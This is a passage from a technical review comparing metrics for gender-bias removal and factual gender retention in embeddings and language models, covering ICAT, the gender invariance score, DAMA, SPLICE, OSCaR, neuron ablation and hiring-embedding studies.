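| GPT-2 medium | 85.9 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 88.3 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 |

These models are old, but they show how the formula weighs language ability against stereotyping. GPT-2 large was better at language than GPT-2 small but got a lower ICAT score because it was more stereotyped. At an *lms* of 90 and an *ss* of 60, ICAT is 72. Lowering *ss* by one point adds 1.8, more than twice the 0.8 gained by raising *lms* by one point. Nadeem and colleagues chose the formula to fit the three reference cases, not to give the two scores these relative weights.

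ICAT can also hide bias, because opposite leanings cancel out. A model that always chose the stereotype on half the items and always chose its opposite on the other half would have a perfect *ss* of 50. Zakizadeh and colleagues make this criticism of StereoSet and similar tests. Scores can also vary widely between individual words. A combination of BERT and GPT-2 models scored 90.8 on items about *grandfather* but 43.2 on items about *mother*, which is worse than choosing at random.

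The bigger problem is that ICAT doesn't test whether a model retains factual gender information, such as that a mother is a woman. A model that couldn't distinguish girls from boys could get a perfect 100, because nothing would make it favor *soft* over *determined*, and it could still rate *fish* as less likely than either.

ICAT is still in use. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) applies it to models whose numbers are stored at lower precision. The paper rescales the score so that 0 is best and 1 is worst, which doesn't change what the score covers.

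### The gender invariance score

Zakizadeh and colleagues measured gender knowledge instead of general language ability. Their fill-in-the-blank test, DiFair, has 984 sentences that make the gender of the missing word clear, such as "So the gentleman was let go from ___ contract". Another 1,522 sentences give no clue to the gender.

For each sentence, let *m* be the probability of the model's most likely male word and *f* the probability of its most likely female word. The gender-specific score (GSS) and the gender-neutral score (GNS) are

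$$\text{GSS} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{specific}} |m - f|, \qquad \text{GNS} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{neutral}} |m - f|$$

The gender invariance score (GIS) is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{GIS} = \frac{2 \times \text{GSS} \times \text{GNS}}{\text{GSS} + \text{GNS}}$$

A human annotator scored 93.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, and XLNet-large, the best of the original models, scored 70.0. Zakizadeh and colleagues then tested five debiasing methods on BERT-base. The arithmetic means in this table are added for comparison.

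| Treatment | GSS | GNS | Arithmetic mean | GIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.02 | 63.91 | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 34.05 | 86.44 | 60.2 | 48.9 |
| Dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| Orthogonal projection | 59.50 | 60.46 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| ADELE | 34.32 | 80.21 | 57.3 | 48.1 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.91 | 91.80 | 52.9 | 24.2 |

ADELE trains small add-on modules on text with the genders swapped. Auto-Debias searches for prompts that bring out the largest differences between male and female words, then trains the model to reduce those differences.

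Counterfactual augmentation made BERT much more neutral and cost it over 40% of its gender-specific score. The arithmetic mean hardly changed, but the harmonic mean fell by 12 points. The reason is clearer if *A* is the arithmetic mean and *d* is half the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{harmonic mean} = A - \frac{d^2}{A}$$

The subtracted term is a penalty for imbalance. For the original BERT, *d* is 2.9 and the penalty is 0.1. After counterfactual augmentation, *d* is 26.2 and the penalty is 11.4.

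The harmonic mean is a sensible choice here. A model with no gender information would have a GSS of 0 and a GNS of 100. The arithmetic mean of these scores would be 50, not far below BERT's, but the harmonic mean would be 0.

But a higher GIS doesn't always mean less bias. With dropout, the GIS of another model, ALBERT-large, rose from 58.5 to 59.5 even though its GNS fell from 90.7 to 71.4, which means it became much more biased on the neutral sentences. Its GSS rose from 43.2 to 51.0, and this outweighed the fall in GNS because the harmonic mean is more sensitive to changes in the lower score. The paper also reports GIS values for the same models that differ by up to about 0.8 points between tables, so dropout's gain of 0.3 for BERT-base is too small to mean anything.

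The gender-specific score also has a flaw. It uses the absolute difference between *m* and *f*, so a model that confidently chose the wrong gender every time could get an excellent score. Suppose a model fills the blank in the sentence about the gentleman with *his* at a probability of 0.90 and *her* at 0.05. The difference is 0.85, and it would still be 0.85 if the two probabilities were swapped.

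The absolute value is useful on the neutral sentences because it stops opposite leanings from cancelling out, as they do in ICAT. On the gender-specific sentences, subtracting the wrong gender's probability from the right gender's would be better. The confident mistake would then score −0.85.

Zakizadeh and colleagues checked how often the model's ten most likely choices included a gendered word. The figure was 98.1% for the original BERT-base and 96.8% after counterfactual augmentation, so they attribute the drop in GSS to lower confidence. But this check accepts both male and female words, so it can't detect wrong answers either.

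### Grammatical gender in Spanish and French

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) combined removal and retention for languages with grammatical gender. The goal was to remove the gender of nouns for things, such as *luna* (moon, feminine) and *sol* (sun, masculine), while keeping the difference between *actor* and *actriz*. The study used nearly 6,000 nouns and 100 pairs of occupation words in each language, with vectors from four contextual models.

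The grammatical gender direction was estimated in three ways and projected out of the embeddings. The centroid method subtracts the average embedding of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns. The other two methods train classifiers to separate masculine from feminine nouns, one using a linear support vector machine and the other linear discriminant analysis.

Their scores compare the gap between masculine and feminine words before and after projection:

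$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{noun gap after}}{\text{noun gap before}}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{occupation gap after}}{\text{occupation gap before}}$$

*R* is the share of the noun gap that projection removed, and *P* is the share of the occupation gap that it preserved. The joint score is their harmonic mean, averaged here over languages, models and sentence types.

| Direction | Removed from nouns, *R* | Preserved in occupations, *P* | Joint score |
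|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

These numbers depend on the axis used to measure the gaps, and the paper describes that axis inconsistently. Two passages describe projecting the edited vectors back onto the direction that was just removed. Every word would then score 0, so *R* would be 1 and both *P* and the joint score would be 0, which contradicts the reported preservation score of 0.821. Xiao and Li probably used the "raw semantic gender direction" mentioned in the definition of the joint score, which would allow the reported results.

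*R* favours the centroid method even with a separate axis. Removing the difference between two averages, as in the single projection by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, makes them equal, which leaves no gap between them along any axis. If the noun gap is the difference between the averages, *R* must be about 1 for the nouns used to find the direction. Xiao and Li tested on held-out nouns, so 0.930 mainly shows that the average difference carries over to new nouns.

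The results for individual settings fit this explanation. Some versions gave less weight to nouns that seemed to carry social associations, so the direction was no longer the plain difference between the averages. For the Spanish model BETO, this lowered *R* from 0.980 to 0.919 or 0.912, while *P* barely changed.

*P* is therefore the more informative of the two columns, and discriminant analysis has the highest *P*. But it also removed less than half of the noun gap, and a method that changed nothing would preserve all the useful information. Neither column measures stereotypes, so a high joint score wouldn't show that a method had removed them from *enfermera* and *enfermero*.

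### Two coefficients from one regression

*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) introduced the regression that the same researchers later used to test 2DAMA. The coefficients *a_s* and *a_f* show how strongly stereotypical and factual gender affect the difference between a model's probabilities for *he* and *she*. The corresponding ratings, *x_s* and *x_f*, both run from −1 for female to 1 for male, so the coefficients are in the same unit. The constant *b* is the predicted difference for a word rated 0 on both. In LLaMA 7B, an early model from Meta, *a_s* was 0.235, *a_f* was 0.320 and *b* was 0.072. *Lifeguard* has a factual rating of 0 and a stereotype rating of 0.6, so its predicted difference is 0.072 + 0.235 × 0.6 = 0.213, or about 21 percentage points in favour of *he*. A word that is male by definition but has no stereotype would get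 0.072 + 0.320 = 0.392.

"Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation" introduces DAMA, a method that edits about a third of a model's layers to project out directions that link professions to pronouns. The paper also reports ICAT for the gender items in StereoSet, and these results show what ICAT misses.

| Model | *a_s* | *a_f* | Share of *a_f* kept | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 12% | 53.7 → 58.5 |
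| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 63% | 54.4 → 59.4 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 50% | 59.9 → 65.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 79% | 57.9 → 61.1 |

ICAT rose by about 5 points in both the 7B and the 13B model, but the 7B model lost nearly all of the influence of factual gender, while the 13B model kept almost two-thirds of it. The two edits would look equally successful if judged by ICAT alone.

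ICAT can also miss damage to ordinary language ability. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with small add-on matrices, gave the 7B model its highest ICAT, 66.0, and kept 82% of *a_f*. But the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, nearly doubled, from 26.1 to 51.1. The *lms* fell only from 95.5 to 89.0, because rejecting a word like *fish* is easy.

The regression has weaknesses too. It explained 49% of the variation in LLaMA 7B's pronoun choices before DAMA and only 21% afterwards, so the coefficients describe the edited model less well. It also uses the difference between the probabilities of *he* and *she*, which can shrink just because the model becomes less likely to use either pronoun. If the probabilities fall from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.03 and 0.01, the difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, although *he* is still three times as likely as *she*.

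#### SPLICE on Llama models

Holstege and colleagues avoided this problem by using the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\log\frac{P(\textit{he})}{P(\textit{she})} = \beta_s x_s + \beta_f x_f + \alpha$$

They used it to test SPLICE, which removes one kind of information while preserving the embedding's covariance with another. They applied SPLICE to the last layer of three Llama models to remove stereotypical gender information while protecting factual gender information. They compared SPLICE with LEACE and SAL, an older method that removes the same covariance without first whitening the data.

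The table gives *e* raised to the power of each coefficient. A one-unit rise in a rating multiplies the odds of *he* against *she* by this number, so 1 means no influence. The last column is calculated from the published figures and compares β_f after the edit with its original value.

| Model | Method | Stereotype | Factual gender | Share of β_f kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 | |
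| | SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 64% |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 91% |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 116% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.2 | |
| | SAL | 0.84 | 4.81 | 52% |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 | 93% |
| | SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.24 | 117% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 | |
| | SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 | 43% |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 | 69% |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 | 88% |

SPLICE kept more factual gender information than LEACE in all three models, and the differences were statistically significant. This result is expected from SPLICE's design when the output is not retrained.

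The best value in the stereotype column is 1, and values below 1 mean that the stereotype has reversed. At 0.79, a more stereotypically male profession makes *he* slightly less likely. LEACE was closest to 1 in every model, though all three methods came fairly close.

The factual column has a similar problem. SPLICE increased the influence of factual gender in both Llama 2 models rather than preserving it. The increase may be harmless, or even useful if it raises the probability of *she* for a waitress. In Llama 3, the influence fell. The comparison also somewhat favours SPLICE, because the regression uses the same factual ratings that SPLICE was set to protect.

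These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier results for 2DAMA, because the two teams edited different layers and used different scales.

### Recalculating the OSCaR results

Removed and retained fractions also work for static embeddings. Dev and colleagues compared OSCaR with three other methods on GloVe and reported bias and retention separately, so the joint scores below are a new calculation from their published numbers.

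For bias, take the WEAT score for occupations, which was 1.768 before debiasing. For retention, take WEAT* with gendered words such as *duke* and *duchess*, which was 1.856. Hard debiasing changed these to 0.241 and 1.554:

1. Fraction of bias removed: 1 − 0.241/1.768 = 0.864
2. Fraction of gender information retained: 1.554/1.856 = 0.837
3. Harmonic mean: 2 × 0.864 × 0.837 / (0.864 + 0.837) = 0.85

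For OSCaR, the two scores were 0.235 and 1.396:

1. Fraction of bias removed: 1 − 0.235/1.768 = 0.867
2. Fraction of gender information retained: 1.396/1.856 = 0.752
3. Harmonic mean: 2 × 0.867 × 0.752 / (0.867 + 0.752) = 0.81

Hard debiasing scores slightly higher. But if the retention test uses first names instead of the gendered words, hard debiasing keeps 0.822/1.874 = 0.439 and OSCaR keeps 1.543/1.874 = 0.823. The joint scores become 0.58 for hard debiasing and 0.84 for OSCaR.

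| Method | Bias removed | Gendered words retained | Joint score | Names retained | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| INLP | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| OSCaR | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Hard debiasing scores 0.158 higher than OSCaR on WEAT* with gendered words, but this lead is too small to rely on because scores from randomly chosen words had a standard deviation of 0.33. The difference on names is much larger, at 0.721.

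A third method, INLP, scores highest if the inference tests replace WEAT and WEAT*. The model should get 100% of neutral sentence pairs right, so the natural measure of removal is the fraction of the gap to 100% that a method closes. INLP raised the share of correct pairs from 29.6% to 53.9%, closing 24.3 of the 70.4 points, or 0.35. It kept 79.3/96.7 = 0.82 of the correct entailments. Its joint score is 0.49, compared with 0.28 for OSCaR, 0.25 for projection and 0.08 for hard debiasing.

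Hard debiasing, OSCaR and INLP can each rank first in the same experiment, depending on which tests go into the formula. The choice of tests matters at least as much as the choice of mean.

The WEAT-based fractions are also too high, because WEAT* falls slowly at first. We can correct for this by converting all the scores to the gap between male and female words, relative to the spread within each group. The joint scores for hard debiasing and OSCaR then fall to 0.65 and 0.55 with gendered words, and to 0.28 and 0.61 with names. The order is unchanged, but none of these scores is close to perfect.

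### Baselines and weights

A joint score is a poor guide if it is high for either an untouched model or one that has lost all gender information, so it helps to know the score for both.

| Score | No debiasing | All gender information erased | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAT | 53.7 for LLaMA 7B | up to 100 | 100 |
| Gender invariance score | 60.8 for BERT-base | 0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic mean of fractions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
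| Harmonic mean of fractions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The harmonic mean of the fractions is easy to read because it is 0 in both cases, but fractions don't show the original scores. Dev and colleagues measured a WEAT score of only 0.535 for work and home before debiasing. Projection lowered it to 0.168, which counts as removing 69% of the bias, but the change is about the size of the variation between random word sets. A table of fractions should therefore include the original scores.

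The fractions also need a rule for values above 1. SPLICE reversed the stereotype in Llama 2 7B, so a plain subtraction would give a removed fraction above 1. Using the absolute value of the remaining coefficient gives 0.82 instead. Retention above 1 could count as 1, with a note that the edit strengthened factual gender.

An ordinary mean gives removal and retention equal weight, which may not suit the application. If *R* is the fraction removed, *K* the fraction retained and *w* the weight on removal, the weighted harmonic mean is

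$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{w}{R} + \dfrac{1 - w}{K}}$$

Limisiewicz and colleagues' results for Llama 3 show how much the weight can matter. LEACE alone removed 68% of the stereotype coefficient and retained 47% of the factual one, while 2DAMA removed 47% and retained 63%.

| Weight on removal | LEACE | 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

LEACE is ahead when the two goals count equally, and 2DAMA is ahead when retention counts twice as much. They tie at a weight of about 0.44. The right weight depends on whether a wrong stereotype or a lost fact does more harm in the application, so it can't be found in the data. Like the target for a bias measure, the weight is best chosen before seeing the results.

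### Pairs and trade-off curves

Reporting both numbers avoids having to choose a weight. Veloso and Schütze do this for stereotypical and factual gender, and Huang, Yan and colleagues do something similar for true shares in *FACT-OR-FAIR* (2025). They tested language and image models against 19 real-world statistics, using objective questions about the statistics and subjective questions where a model shouldn't apply a population's average to an individual. They scored factuality and fairness separately and proved that the two trade off.

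When methods are scored on both bias removal and information retention, one method clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. In the recalculated GloVe results, OSCaR beats projection by this standard on both gendered words and names. Hard debiasing and OSCaR score about the same on removal, and which one retains more information depends on the test. For Llama 3, neither LEACE nor 2DAMA clearly beats the other.

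Many methods have a setting that controls their strength, so each can produce several pairs of measurements. INLP can run for more or fewer rounds, and 2DAMA has a threshold for which directions to keep. Each setting gives one point on a graph of bias removal against information retention. The best points form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, where improving one measure means giving up some of the other.

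Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) showed in *Fair Enough* that comparing methods at only one setting each can be very misleading. They used the Bias in Bios collection and divided the people into four groups by gender and economic status. They measured how accurately each method predicted a profession and how fair that accuracy was across the groups. Their method of comparison also applies to the trade-off between removing stereotypes and keeping factual gender information, although they studied a different trade-off.

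They measured each result by its distance from the ideal point, where accuracy *p* and fairness *q* are both 1:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(1 - p)^2 + (1 - q)^2}$$

They then chose a setting for each method under several rules. Besides INLP, they tested three versions of adversarial training, in which a model learns to predict professions while other networks learn to predict each person's group from the model's representations. The table shows distances multiplied by 100. Lower is better except in the last row.

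| Rule for choosing the setting | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Area under the curve (higher is better) | 39.8 | 43.6 | **44.5** | 44.0 |

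Every method ranks first under at least one selection rule. Selecting for maximum fairness is especially risky. The original model had an accuracy of about 82% and a fairness of about 58%, which puts it roughly 46 points from the ideal of 100% on both. INLP at its fairest was 70.2 points away, much worse by this measure than no debiasing.

Han and colleagues propose comparing the area under each curve, which uses all the settings and so doesn't depend on choosing one. By this measure, DADV is slightly ahead of A-ADV. But the area includes settings that nobody would use, and if two curves cross, the method with the larger area may be worse in the range that matters.

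They therefore also suggest a partial area, which covers only results above a minimum level of accuracy or fairness. For gender in embeddings, the minimum could be a retention level. A translation program might need to keep 95% of factual gender, since a gender error changes who a sentence is about. For a program that ranks job applicants, the minimum could be 0, so the comparison would depend on bias and on how well the embedding still represents an applicant's skills.

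Drawing such a curve takes little extra work when the method is a projection, because each setting needs only a new matrix and another run of the tests. The setting should be chosen on one set of words or sentences and scored on another, as in Han and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise the chosen setting will look better than it is, particularly on small tests like the 40 held-out questions in SemBias.

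## Checking the result in language models and applications

A debiasing method can score well on a test and still do harm in the program that uses the embedding or model. Tests of finished systems have shown several ways this can happen, though some of those tests are flawed.

### Stereotypes and facts in the same neurons

Veloso and Schütze built their benchmark, GKnow, from short prompts that give a clue about someone's gender and call for a gendered answer. In "The sister is nice, isn't", the clue is *sister* and the expected answer is *she*. "The nurse is nice, isn't" has the same expected answer, but only because of a stereotype. The clue can be a pronoun, a name, an explicit word such as *female*, a noun with factual gender, or a stereotyped occupation or adjective. The answer can be any of these kinds except the clue's own. That makes 20 combinations, eight of which involve a stereotype.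 The full benchmark has 91,490 prompts, of which Veloso and Schütze used 6,992.

They first looked for circuits, small parts of a neural network that can do a task more or less on their own. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in the person's gender and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the answer. They then added connections to the circuit 10,000 at a time, starting with those that contributed most, until it reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. In models of this size, 10,000 connections are less than 1% of the total.

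The circuits for stereotyped and factual prompts were largely interchangeable. In Llama-3.1-8b, the circuit for naming the gender of someone described by a stereotype, such as a "nurturing person", reproduced all of the model's performance on prompts where the clue was a pronoun. Some overlap is expected because the prompts share much of their wording and their possible answers. Circuits for naming a gender did slightly better on other prompts that ask for a gender (77.2% on average) than on prompts that ask for a pronoun (72.9%), so part of each circuit may just handle the form of the question.

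The second experiment is more direct. Veloso and Schütze estimated how much each neuron contributes to a stereotyped answer. They raised the neuron's value from 0 to its normal level *w̄* in 20 steps and added up the gradients, which show how fast the answer's probability *P* changes at each step:

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{\bar w}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\left.\frac{\partial P}{\partial w}\right|_{w = \frac{k}{20}\bar w}$$

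The result approximates *P* at the neuron's normal level minus *P* at 0. A neuron therefore ranks high if switching it off would make the stereotyped answer much less likely. They set the top 10 neurons to 0, then the top 50, and tested the model on new prompts. Because they chose the neurons this way, a fall in stereotyped answers is expected, so the effect on factual answers is more informative. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8b.

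| Prompts | Answer | Before | 10 neurons off | 50 neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Stereotyped gender | 67.66% | 63.59% | 47.03% |
| | Opposite gender | 28.90% | 26.38% | 23.81% |
| | Neutral word | 3.43% | 10.03% | 29.16% |
| Factual | Correct gender | 91.49% | 90.12% | 79.86% |
| | Wrong gender | 7.17% | 7.92% | 12.38% |
| | Neutral word | 1.33% | 1.96% | 7.77% |

The percentages are average probabilities for three candidate answers, which add up to 100. The neutral word is *they* or *person*.

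The stereotyped answer lost 20.6 points on the stereotyped prompts, but the correct answer for words like *sister* also lost 11.6 points. With only the stereotyped prompts, this would look like a success. StereoSet wouldn't detect the second loss either, because it also leaves out factual gender. The stereotyped option lost 2.7 points on StereoSet, though this change wasn't statistically significant.

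The edit lowered the stereotyped answer by 20.6 points and the correct factual answer by 11.6. Everything the stereotyped answer lost went to the neutral word, *they*, which also took 5 points from the opposite gender. If we compare only the two genders, the stereotyped answer's share fell from 70.1% to 66.4%, while the correct factual answer's share fell from 92.7% to 86.6%. The edit did achieve something, because *they* is a good answer for a nurse, but it did more to confuse the genders of words like *sister* than to balance those of words like *nurse*.

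Some of the change may also come from damage to the model's grammar. Veloso and Schütze switched off five neurons in Olmo-7b and looked at the ten most likely next words for stereotyped prompts that call for a pronoun. Among these words, personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

Two controls support the main result. Switching off 50 random neurons in Llama changed neither the stereotyped nor the factual score by more than 0.02 points. Switching off 50 neurons that ranked high only for stereotyped prompts slightly raised the stereotyped answer, from 67.67% to 67.96%. So the neurons that noticeably affected stereotypes were mostly ones that also contribute to factual gender. One neuron in Olmo, for example, lowers the probability of *she*, *her* and *woman*, and it ranked high for choosing pronouns after names, factual nouns and stereotyped words.

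The damage depends on the model and on how one disables the neurons. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons to their average values instead of 0, Llama lost 6.1 points on stereotyped answers and 3.3 on factual ones. Olmo lost more on factual answers (32.5 points) than on stereotyped ones (13.9).

These findings don't prove that factual and stereotypical gender are inseparable. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited directions that combine many neurons, which preserved more factual gender than plain erasure did, with little harm to tasks unrelated to gender. The GKnow results come from two fairly small models, tested only in English. Larger models might separate facts from stereotypes more clearly, and results could be quite different in languages with grammatical gender.

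### How debiasing made a classifier more biased

Debiasing can remove stereotypes from an embedding and still make an application that uses it less fair. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a neural network to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from their biography. Their version of the Bias in Bios dataset contained 397,340 biographies. The network used GloVe vectors, which stayed fixed during training.

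Bias here is the gap in accuracy between men and women in the same occupation. If the network correctly classifies 80% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.10. The table gives the average gap over all occupations. The last column shows how often a probe correctly predicted a person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Average gap | Gender probe |
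|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing removes the gender component from neutral words and keeps it in words like *she*. It made the gap 31% larger and slightly raised the accuracy of the gender probe.

Prost and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noise. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, but their small gender components add up. In the original embedding, the average gender component of a whole biography was −0.166 for men and −0.138 for women, where negative means male. The two groups overlapped so much that this average was only a weak sign of a person's gender. The gendered words alone separated the groups clearly, with men below 0 and women above.

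Suppose two biographies each have 19 neutral words and one pronoun. The pronoun's component is 0.6 for *she* and −0.6 for *he*. The neutral words average −0.20 in the woman's biography and −0.12 in the man's, perhaps because she writes about engineering and he about teaching.

| | Woman's biography | Man's biography |
|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | (19 × −0.20 + 0.6) / 20 = −0.160 | (19 × −0.12 − 0.6) / 20 = −0.144 |
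| After hard debiasing | 0.6 / 20 = 0.03 | −0.6 / 20 = −0.03 |

Before debiasing, the woman's biography looks slightly more male than the man's. Afterwards, the neutral words contribute nothing to the average, so its sign gives each person's gender. A network trained on data in which most surgeons are men can then use this cleaner signal.

Strong debiasing, the adjusted version, treats every word as neutral, including *he* and *she*, and gives both words in each equalised pair the same vector. This cut the gap by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Both steps seem to matter. Projecting every word without equalising the pairs gave a gap of 0.103, worse than no debiasing, and equalising alone gave 0.080. Prost and colleagues suspect that projection by itself leaves too much information in the explicitly gendered words.

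The paper doesn't report how much these figures vary between training runs, so small differences, such as the one between strong debiasing and deleting gendered words, may be noise. Strong debiasing also kept the information needed to recognise occupations but deliberately erased the difference between *he* and *she*, so the result is not a balance between removing stereotypes and keeping facts. That suits this classifier, but a program that has to infer that a matriarch is a woman would do badly with the same embedding.

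### Do embedding scores predict bias in applications?

Embedding scores don't reliably predict bias in applications, so checking for that bias requires building a classifier. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested the relationship between the two with hundreds of models. They made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased by changing the training text or moving the finished vectors. For each version, they compared the WEAT score with the bias of a program that used the embedding.

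One program worked out whom a pronoun refers to. It was tested on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". Each sentence has a counterpart with the other pronoun, and a biased program does better on the version that fits the stereotype. The other programs detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

No relationship between WEAT and bias in the application held across all the conditions. For pronouns, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias when the application used word2vec and none when it used fastText. For English hate speech, one of the two measures of bias rose with WEAT when the researchers moved the vectors, but fell as WEAT rose when they changed the training text. For gender in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise testing the application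 directly.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, replied that the comparison had measured different stereotypes in the embeddings and in the application. The WEAT tests of the embeddings covered career and family, maths and art, and science and art, whereas WinoBias, which tests the application, covers occupations. Katô and Miyao repeated the study with 45 embeddings and took the WEAT words from the application's test data.

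| WEAT words | Correlation with pronoun bias | Correlation with hate-speech bias |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Taken from the application's test data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

Matching the words made a large difference for pronouns and little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that resolving a pronoun depends on how close an occupation is to *he* or *she* in the embedding, which is also what WEAT measures. A tweet that contains a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech. Even for pronouns, the program's F1 score still had a gap of about 0.1 when the embedding's WEAT score was 0, so Katô and Miyao advise against using WEAT in place of the application test.

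Work on contextual models has had similarly mixed results. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in language models trained to recognise occupations from biographies, and a test based on pairs of sentences correlated less, but the study compared only five models, which is very few for a correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation from an earlier study that had used the same dataset for both measurements. When the internal bias measure used WinoBias instead, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

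In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result. They trained Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 to give similar probabilities to *women* and *men* when answering questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In most settings, the models then also made fairer predictions on datasets about credit, employment and income. This is better evidence than a correlation between existing models, because the researchers changed the models and observed the effect. But their benchmarks measure stereotypes, so the effect on factual gender information is unknown.

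The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An embedding score can predict bias in an application that relies on the same words in much the same way, but it is a poor guide to bias in other applications. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also notes that such a score can change without changing a system's behaviour.

### Current embedding models in hiring

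Two studies from 2026 tested current text-embedding models on hiring tasks and measured both bias and usefulness. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) used 4,019 invented freelancer profiles in five languages. They made a second version of 669 profiles, changing only gender cues such as pronouns, grammatical endings and job titles. They then ranked both versions against the same competitors for 200 project descriptions.

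The table shows four of the 11 models. Ranking quality is 1 for a perfect ranking. Top-ten overlap is the share of cases in which both twins reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did. Direction runs from −1, where the masculine version always ranks higher, to 1, where the feminine version does.

| Model | Ranking quality | Overlap, English | Overlap, French | Average shift, French | Direction, French |
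|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 114 places | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 106 places | −0.22 |
| Nomic Embed (v2) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 198 places | −0.82 |
| E5 (base) | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 525 places | −0.99 |

Every model looks fair in English, where the twins differ by only a few pronouns, but there are large differences in French, Spanish and German. Most shifts happen far down the list, where recruiters rarely look, so the overlap matters more than the average shift.

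The direction score can also be misleading. For E5 (base) in English, it is −0.99 even though the average shift is less than half a place. Arctic Embed (small) has a perfect overlap in Spanish, but Jouanneau and colleagues warn that this mainly English model may just be insensitive to Spanish word endings.

Arctic Embed (v2, large) has the best ranking quality of the models compared and shows little preference for either gender, so usefulness and fairness need not conflict. However, the study looks only at finished models and doesn't apply any debiasing.

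In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested two ways of reducing bias. They used 24,000 synthetic CVs and nine embedding models, including two from OpenAI, and trained a network to predict suitability scores that were deliberately biased by gender. The first method, scrubbing, removes names, pronouns and titles from the text. The second, adversarial training, makes gender harder to predict from the network's internal vectors.

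The dataset also has unbiased scores. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used these to identify the 100 best applicants and checked how many of them appeared in the network's top 100. These are the results for text-embedding-3-large.

| Treatment | Best men found | Best women found | Error against biased scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.9% | 47.0% | 0.074 |
| Adversarial training | 95.9% | 56.9% | 0.031 |
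| Scrubbing | 85.7% | 70.6% | 0.087 |
| Both | 83.7% | 72.5% | 0.043 |

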